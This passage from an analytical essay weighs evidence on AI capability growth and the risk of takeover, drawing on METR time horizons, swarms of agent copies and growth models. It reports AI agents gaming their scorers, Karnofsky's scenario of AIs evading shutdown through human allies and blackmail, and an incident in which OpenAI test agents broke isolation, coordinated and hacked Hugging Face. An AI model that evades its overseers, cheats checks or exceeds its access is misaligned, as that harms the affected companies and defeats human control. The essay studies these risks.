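where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, as it should.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks come from a few technical fields, so the horizon doesn't imply that the agent can do everything a person can do in two hours. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals the next fault.

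Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024. A larger set of tasks strengthened those signs, and in January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next big update, came in November and tested public models on skills that matter for AI research. According to reporting by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

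Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (about 2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings. If the trend continues, that would take 20 months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

Forecasters who follow the subject closely have been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the end of 2026 with a median of 24 hours and only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, and Astra's working week is close to the 40-hour figure.

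### What 80% success changes

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, accepts that the newest models are much better at coding than earlier ones, but objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI. Requiring 80% success does shorten the time horizons a lot. The table gives METR's estimates for three models on its first set of tasks.

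| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

The first two rows come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the third from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes, so the apparent gain in ability depends heavily on which horizon is used.

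Part of this comes from the shape of the curve. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, *h* and *b*, so it can't fit success on short tasks and success on long tasks separately. METR (2026) notes that when a model gets better at very hard tasks, its 80% horizon can fall, because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve and make it cross 80% at a shorter task length. Using the same formula to calculate 95% horizons gives about four minutes for GPT-5 and two for Opus 4.5, which would make the better model the less reliable one, and I don't think anyone should believe that. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones.

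METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and the 80% horizon has risen from 27 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as putting it at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. So models have become more reliable on tasks of a given length, as well as succeeding at longer ones. The complaint that 50% is a low bar is therefore a good reason to lower the estimate of the current level by a few doublings, but it isn't evidence that progress has stopped.

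### Why the newest values are unreliable

METR has been running out of tasks that models fail, which it needs to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

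The number of long tasks has been small throughout. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that decided the horizons of the leading models of 2025, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Most of those 14 were security exercises or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies also train their models to do. The post doesn't accuse the companies of trying to raise their METR scores, and they have commercial reasons to want those skills. But a test made up of tasks that companies train for will overstate how much their models have improved at everything else.

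METR's January update shows how much the choice of tasks affects the estimates. With the new set of tasks, the same models got different results. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The trend also looked steeper because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The new set had 31 long tasks, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

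An agent may also cheat by finding a way to pass the automatic check without doing the job, and evaluators then have to decide whether to count that run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. In June 2026, METR got three different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted such runs, and it didn't consider the figures robust.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the human times matter. METR's analysis treats them as exact, although some rest on one or two attempts and others are guesses. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, because an error that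 multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the slope of the trend line. However, stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the slope, and ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs only a modest improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's figures, the leading models went from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, so much of that tenfold gain required little improvement. Growth since then has been in the range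 where each doubling is harder, so the chart understates the progress it represents.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

Even a precise time horizon would describe only the kind of task tested. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks are so artificial that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. METR's tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. Because a program must be able to score the results, the tasks leave little room for judgment. Witkin also thinks the people whose completion times set the scale were too few and too unrepresentative.

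METR accepts much of this. It times people who are new to each task, so someone who knew the project might finish a two-hour task in far less time. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, though it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined.

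In the November update, METR tested models on some tasks that depend on judgment. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers scored the results and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. A plausible reason models do better at mathematics and coding is that much of their recent progress there came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. That works best when a program can recognise success at once, and no existing program can quickly tell whether a new line of research was worth starting.

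Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from longer office tasks. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test with realistic assignments in eleven fields and a default limit of eight hours for each. In one assignment, the model works on a fictional private equity deal and must search about 2,000 files for the relevant facts. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Some of the low scores in cybersecurity and biology occurred because safety filters blocked the model, so those scores are weaker evidence of its ability.

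Results from the companies' own work are also well below what the benchmarks suggest. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents' unaided success rate on these tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

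These results support Marcus and Witkin's view of current AI. An AI that can do a week of well-specified programming can't be trusted with a week of a lawyer's or analyst's ordinary work. It is less clear what the results imply for the next few years. GDPx had only one round of results by late 2026, and its 12% is well above where ARC-AGI-3 started. But ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath have definite right answers, so past progress on them may be a poor guide to progress on work that doesn't. I expect AI to improve first at the parts of office work that a program can grade, and I wouldn't be surprised if the rest took much longer.

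### Can models learn on the job?

A new employee is often of little use in the first week and very useful after a year. Most of what they learn isn't written down, such as which client needs careful handling and why the obvious solution failed last time. A language model normally stops learning when its training ends. It can use the information it is given, including notes from earlier sessions, but doing a job a hundred times doesn't change the model the way practice changes a person.

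Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, has pressed this objection for a year and a half. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He estimates that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and well-specified coding is a small part of that. He points out that GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job.

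Yet Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI could become very good at AI research while remaining poor at ordinary jobs, because AI research, like mathematics, has plenty of results that a computer can check. AI might then advance as much in one year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6. By the end of that year, skill in this one field could have produced systems with the general learning ability that today's lack.

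Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that researchers first have to turn a vague goal, such as learning like a person, into a measure that a model can't satisfy by cheating. She thinks that is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one purpose have often turned out to be general. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, to improve translation, and it was later used to write programs and produce images.

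The transformer is a fair example, but researchers chose it in hindsight from many ideas that never spread beyond their first use. METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful to its staff also supports Wu's objection. Designing good measures is part of AI research, and models were bad at it in November 2026. People could keep doing that part, which would slow the process but not stop it. ARC-AGI-3 slightly favours Patel, since unfamiliar games are one of his examples and scores on them rose very fast. But working out a game in one sitting is much easier than learning a job over a year.

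The continual-learning objection is therefore strong evidence that AI can't yet replace most workers. It's weaker evidence about the date in premise 1, because that premise requires an AI that can do AI research, and such an AI could still be very bad at video editing.

### Which abilities would a threat need?

An AI system can be dangerous without being good at everything, and the abilities it needs depend on the kind of danger. If a criminal uses AI to break into computers, the AI only has to supply technical skill, because the criminal chooses the target, judges whether the plan is sensible and learns from past mistakes. An AI that acted against everyone on its own would need all of these abilities.

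Cybersecurity gives the clearest example of how far one skill can go. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no defenders responding to the attack, so a well-guarded company would have been harder to take over. Still, the model did this while similar systems were failing at routine office work, and those failures did not make the network safer.

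Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to an employer. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* makes the general point that people need a high success rate when success is hard to verify or failure has serious consequences. A surgeon who succeeded 30% of the time would do terrible harm, but a burglar who could try a thousand doors without getting caught would do very well at that rate. Marcus's complaint about the 50% bar is a good argument against handing important work to these systems, but a much weaker argument that they can't do damage.

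The sceptic's best answer is that a plan with many steps can fail at any of them. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Over 100 steps, it falls below 1%. If just one of the 20 steps needs a skill at which the AI succeeds only 10% of the time, the plan's chance of success is less than 4%. Even if the AI were perfect at the other 19, the chance would be only 10%.

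Recovering from failures changes these numbers a lot. If the AI notices four out of five of its failures and can retry the step once, its success rate at each step rises from 95% to 98.8%, and the 20-step plan succeeds about 79% of the time. If it notices every failure, the plan succeeds about 95% of the time. Recovery is relatively easy in software, since an agent can run the program, see that it crashes and try again. It would be harder when taking power from people, because a mistake can warn them. If each step carried a 1% risk of an error that gives the whole plan away, the AI would have an 82% chance of getting through 20 steps undetected, but only a 37% chance over 100 steps.

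Real failures aren't independent, however. If mistakes came at a constant rate, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. That would be 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, but the measured values were 25 and 27 minutes. These models failed some short tasks and completed some very long ones, so task length explains much less of their failure than a constant error rate would imply. METR also found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

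The same pattern may apply to newer models and other kinds of work. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, got 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis right five times out of five, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. If every question were equally hard, that would require a 91% chance of success on each attempt. But the model could also be getting those questions right nearly every time and the rest wrong nearly every time.

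This partly weakens and partly supports the argument about long plans. A plan could be very long and still succeed if the AI can do every step reliably. But when the AI lacks the ability for a step, trying again doesn't help, and it has to find an alternative, such as a different plan or a person who can do that step. It must recognise what it's bad at and judge which alternative is likely to work, often without any quick way to check. As of late 2026, this sort of judgment is among the things models do worst. That is a real obstacle for an AI acting alone, but much less of one for a competent criminal who uses the AI for the steps it does well and does the rest personally.

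## Can a single machine do much against billions of people?

An AI that can't do some step of a plan has to find somebody who can. That would be hard for a machine acting alone against more than eight billion people who control the armies, the power stations and the off switches. This is why the "too singular" objection is appealing. Some critics go further and argue that advanced intelligence won't be a single mind.

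### The argument that intelligence is social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the most ambitious version of this argument in their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the usual picture of the singularity, "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence", is almost certainly wrong.

They argue first that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then created institutions that could plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system as a whole worked.

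Language models learned from the written record of all this, so Evans and colleagues see them as the next step in the same sequence. They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents that will copy themselves, divide up tasks and argue with each other. They write that a "monolithic singularity" framework leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never ...". They would rather governments design institutions in which AI systems check other AI systems. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine risk assessments from another branch of government.

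Their second reason is that even a single model seems to think by debating with itself. This comes from an experimental study that two of the three also worked on.

### What the society-of-thought study found

Developers use reinforcement learning to train a *reasoning model* to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. An *instruction-tuned* model has learned to follow requests but hasn't had this extra training. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four instruction-tuned models. The four included a close relative of each reasoning model, built from the same base, which made the comparison fair.

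Another language model counted four signs of conversation in every chain of thought: a question followed by its answer, a shift in point of view, a conflict between two views, and a reconciliation of them. On the same problems, and after adjusting for text length, R1's chains of thought were about 35 percentage points more likely than the related model's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in point of view. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, R1 repeatedly raised and rejected possibilities, while the related model went straight to "a reasonable estimate", which was wrong.

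When a model reports several "voices" in a text, they may not be there. To check, the researchers gave the judging model 1,196 transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It did less well at identifying who said what, assigning 69% of the text correctly when there were four speakers.

Two further experiments tested whether the conversational style helps. In the first, Kim and colleagues took a smaller model trained to imitate R1 and found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they strengthened that pattern while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed it, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

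In the second experiment, a small model trained on the same game and was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. As it improved, it began to question and contradict itself more often, even though this wasn't rewarded. Models that had first practised on written dialogues also learned faster than models that had practised on monologues about the same problems. Early in training, one dialogue model scored 38% and its monologue counterpart 28%. In a different pair, the scores ended up at 40% and 18%.

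Models that learn to reason by trial and error tend to write as if several people were arguing, and this style can help. Evans and colleagues go further, writing that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models such as R1 on hard problems. But the experiments that changed the style used models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, mostly on a number game, and R1 has 671 billion. The evidence for R1 itself is a statistical association. Part of the benefit may also come from plain checking, because the model with the strengthened conversational pattern checked its results nearly six more times per problem. Kim and colleagues' own analysis attributes a little under a quarter of the gain to checking and similar strategies. The rest could come from the social style or from something they didn't measure.

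### From how models think to who has power

Even if the social explanation is entirely right, all the voices in a chain of thought still come from one set of parameters, run on hardware that one company controls, and lead to one answer. A chess player who imagines the opponent's replies is also holding a kind of debate, but this doesn't make the player less of a threat to the opponent. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether a chain of thought is a discussion among a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion, but the distinction hardly matters to how much power a machine could have.

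The historical argument has a similar gap, because showing that a powerful intelligence has many parts doesn't show that power will be divided. Even if human intelligence is a collective achievement, chimpanzees' survival now depends on what people decide. Bureaucracy was a social invention too, and it helped rulers tax and conscript far more people than they could have met. Evans and colleagues themselves point out that a state or a corporation acts with a collective agency that none of its members can fully control. Bostrom's definition of a singleton also allows it to contain many different agents.

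Evans and colleagues don't say that a world of many agents would be safe. They call their vision neither utopian nor dystopian, and they want institutions because they expect conflict. But their forecast is a problem for anyone who thinks humans are safe because there are so many of them. Even 200 billion agents, at the low end of "hundreds of billions", would outnumber people by 25 to 1.

Their complaint about policy is partly fair. A government that prepared only for one giant machine would be poorly equipped to deal with a million smaller ones. But many of the policies inspired by fear of a giant machine, such as testing a dangerous model before release or protecting it from theft, are just as useful when somebody runs a million copies of it.

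### One trained model is not one worker

A company that trains a model can run as many copies as its hardware allows. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used this fact in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* to argue that AI could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems of roughly human ability that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He left for later why the systems would do so.

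His figures came from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need. Karnofsky assumed that training the system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running it would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the operations used in training would be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

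One objection is that people could switch off the servers. Cold Takes answers that the AIs would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They could recruit human allies by persuasion, payment or blackmail and have them rent property and computers, which would look like an ordinary business from outside. Karnofsky admits that this part is speculative. The plan also requires a very large number of copies to keep it secret, and any of them might give it away by mistake.

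### How many copies could run today?

Karnofsky's 300 million depends on a guess about a future system. A simpler calculation works for present language models and doesn't require knowing the model's size. Let *N* be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* operations. During training it also works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about another 4*N* operations per token. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

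Now let the same hardware run the finished model for as long as the training took. If it can process *T* tokens in that time, then

2*N* × *T* = 6*ND*, so *T* = 3*D*.

Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same hardware could produce 60 trillion tokens, or about 6.9 million a second. That is enough to run roughly 700,000 copies at once at 10 tokens a second each, which is close to the average rate per agent in the Bun port. Those copies could form nearly 11,000 teams the size of the one that did the port.

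This calculation assumes that the company uses all its hardware to run the model, that the hardware works as efficiently as it did in training, and that every token is output. None of these assumptions is realistic. Chips often sit partly idle when generating text because they must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory. Paying customers need some of the capacity. Agents also spend many of their tokens reading files and command results, and each token takes more computation in a long text because the model has to refer back to what came before. The table applies illustrative reductions for these factors one after another.

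| Assumption | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| All hardware, full efficiency, output only | 694,000 |
| Generating text is a quarter as efficient as training | 174,000 |
| Customers also use half the capacity | 87,000 |
| Half the remaining capacity also goes on reading | 43,000 |

Other changes would raise the number, such as training smaller models to imitate the large one or building new data centres. Hidden reasoning reduces how much finished text each copy produces but doesn't change how many copies can run.

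Even the top row is far below the figure in Cold Takes. Running 700,000 copies for 100 days is about 190,000 years of work, compared with Karnofsky's 300 million years. To match him at 10 tokens a second, the model would need about 1,700 times as much training data, because his imaginary system had a much higher ratio of training compute to running compute. At today's ratio, there would be one copy for every 11,500 people. His argument then depends heavily on its second stage, in which the copies earn money and acquire more hardware, which would require chips that people make and sell.

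Still, 43,000 copies would be a very large workforce for any single project. They could work all week without sleeping, and most projects that matter, including attacks, face far fewer human opponents than that. How much the copies could achieve depends on whether together they do anything close to 43,000 times the work of one.

### Do copies add up?

Naam doubts that a single machine could do much against billions of people. He made his broader case against an imminent intelligence explosion in September 2026 on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. According to Smith, Naam followed it with a post arguing that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

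Simple probability partly supports that view. If one copy has a 10% chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies solves it, and a 99% chance with 44 copies. Further copies add almost nothing on that problem, though they can work on others. But attempts by copies of one model aren't independent. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and a thousand more attempts might have failed too.

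Shared errors also limit what copies gain by pooling their judgments. Suppose *n* copies each make an estimate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent advisers, and a million copies are still worth about ten. People share errors as well, but they have had different teachers and different lives, whereas the copies have had exactly the same training. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, makes a related point in a friendly reply to the *Science* essay: collectives can produce stupidity as well as intelligence.

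Coordination also uses tokens and time. Li's team at the University of British Columbia (2026) took systems made of several cooperating agents and rebuilt many of them as one agent with a set of skills. Lamb reports in *Many Multi-Agent Systems Are a Workaround, Not a Destination* that the single agent used 53.7% fewer tokens and took about half as long, with output of comparable quality. However, these were benchmark tasks, and a task that one agent can handle comfortably is a poor test of how useful a large team can be.

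Swarms of agents seem to do better on large projects. Models Do Things' *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I* describes two from early 2026. The software company Cursor had 2,000 agents write a web browser in a week, and Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system. The blogger had expected agents to fail at such projects because they couldn't keep up human-like roles in a team, but Anthropic's agents didn't need to. A simple program started an agent, let it work until it stopped and then started another.

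Cursor's agents saved about 30,000 sets of changes, or only about 15 each over the week. Without a second run using 200 agents, nobody can say how much the other 1,800 added. Both projects, like the Bun port, also divided easily into parts that a computer could test. Many copies can get a lot done on that kind of work. The evidence for diminishing returns is more convincing when the copies all have to agree on one plan, or when they are all wrong about the same thing.

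### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, both happened on a much larger scale, and nobody had planned it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but some found a way to leave messages where others would see them, and several hundred went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

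The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone in. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

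The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. It also handed out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents invented rules for pausing or vetoing an action, set up personal mailboxes, and began to sign messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Being copies may have helped, since agents often understood terse messages with hardly any context.

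Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that the rest of the group could learn from the results. Many of these agents were close to the end of their budgets or had already concluded that they would fail, so they believed they had little to lose. Recruiters sometimes pressured them by pointing this out.

The coordination was also wasteful. Agents duplicated each other's work and overwrote each other's files. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. The list of messages grew so long that it was awkward to read. Several agents reported patterns in the system's crashes that turned out not to exist.

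The mistake that set the agents back most was one they shared. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass. But from a paper about the test, they concluded that a second check of their records would disqualify any agent that had got the answers improperly. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. As far as METR could tell, they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, although many of their runs ended suddenly on 12 July and might otherwise have got further.

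METR thinks the 1,200 agents still reached some goals that a single agent of the same ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. But it can't say how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and there is no good reason to think they achieved 1,200 times as much as one agent would have.

### Did the agents have a common purpose?

METR had AI systems classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack. An agent could have several reasons.

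| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents wanted to pass the test, and each would have wanted that even without the others. Their goals matched because OpenAI had given them all the same kind of task. The investigators found no sign that the agents were working against people as such. In the cases METR saw where agents discussed falsifying their own records, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which may explain part of their eagerness to help.

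That is very different from the conspiracy that Cold Takes asks readers to imagine, but it weakens the idea that agents need a shared hostile aim or a long time to plan before they can do harm together. Many of these agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The report describes one that refused altogether, but more than 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began joined it.

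The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR warns that this may have made the agents look better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. Its staff didn't examine whether the agents would have done anything worse. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get.

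People regained control of Hugging Face's systems. The company shut the agents out on 13 July, and some of those still running reported on their message board that their access had stopped working, then waited. Preventing the agents from organising was harder. An earlier message board was hosted on an internal software store, which went down on 4 July because agents were using it so heavily. OpenAI wiped that board on 6 July, but new agents had another one running two days later. OpenAI also reports that agents broke into more of its own infrastructure after 13 July.

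The Hugging Face incident is a good reason not to settle the question by comparing the number of machines with the number of people. On Saturday 11 July, the agents faced only one company's security, and 700 of them were enough to get through it. Seizing power from people in general would be a far larger task, and these agents couldn't find out how their own test was scored. They were also all OpenAI models, so their readiness to cooperate is weak evidence about what rival companies' systems would do.

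## Can AI research done by AI speed itself up?

Running more copies of a model doesn't make each copy more capable, so the fast-takeoff scenario also requires the models to improve, with AI doing much of the work. I. J. Good thought that once machines could design machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It might not, because although better AI speeds up research, research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. When the process is written as equations, the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

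### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

*Optimization power* is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of progress depends on the ratio of the two, so if a company puts in ten times the effort but the problems have become ten times harder, progress continues at the old rate. Once AI does much of the work, every improvement adds to the effort, so optimization power grows by itself, but it is less clear how recalcitrance changes.

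More recent work often combines the two in one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ.

Here *A* is some measure of the AI's capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, and *k* sets the pace at the start. The exponent *r* determines how strongly current capability speeds up further improvement. If research effort grows in proportion to *A*, recalcitrance stays constant when *r* = 1, rises as the AI improves when *r* is below 1, and falls when *r* is above 1.

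The three cases in the table all start from *A* = 1 with *k* = ln 2 (about 0.69) a year, so they begin at the same speed.

| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 56 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8 | no value |

With *r* = 1, capability doubles every year. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so capability keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. With *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The first takes ten months, the second takes seven, and infinitely many fit into about 2.9 years. At that point the curve has a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity.

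The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he explains that a curve that rises to infinity only has to fit for a while, as an exponential fits a growing population until food runs short. The curve could still describe an enormous rise in capability before it stopped fitting.

### What determines *r*

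Economists can take the exponent apart with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain ordinary technological growth:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

In this model, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two parameters describe problems that arise as research expands.

The parameter λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers sometimes work on the same idea without knowing it, and large teams are harder to coordinate. With λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

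The parameter β (beta) represents how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves. If β = 0.5, then once the technology is twice as good, the same team's annual percentage improvement falls to 71% of its earlier rate. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth keep slowing forever.

AI changes this because the research can produce more researchers. Let *A* now be the AI's computational efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing, and let *C* be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Their total labour is then *L* = *C* × *A*. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

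d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*CA*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β) = δ*C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

If *C* stays constant, the part in front is just a constant *k*, so

*r* = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is therefore faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. In the example above, each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies research output by 1.74. But ideas also become harder to find, so the same research output yields only 71% of the percentage gain it did before. Multiplying the two effects gives about 1.23, so the growth rate rises by 23% with every doubling. If β were 1 instead of 0.5, the same research output would yield only half the gain it did before, and the growth rate would fall by 13% with every doubling.

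Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Because the AI researchers never get cleverer, the model is pessimistic about what self-improvement could do. It is optimistic in other ways, since it assumes that AI does all the research and never has to wait for an experiment.

### The time each pass takes

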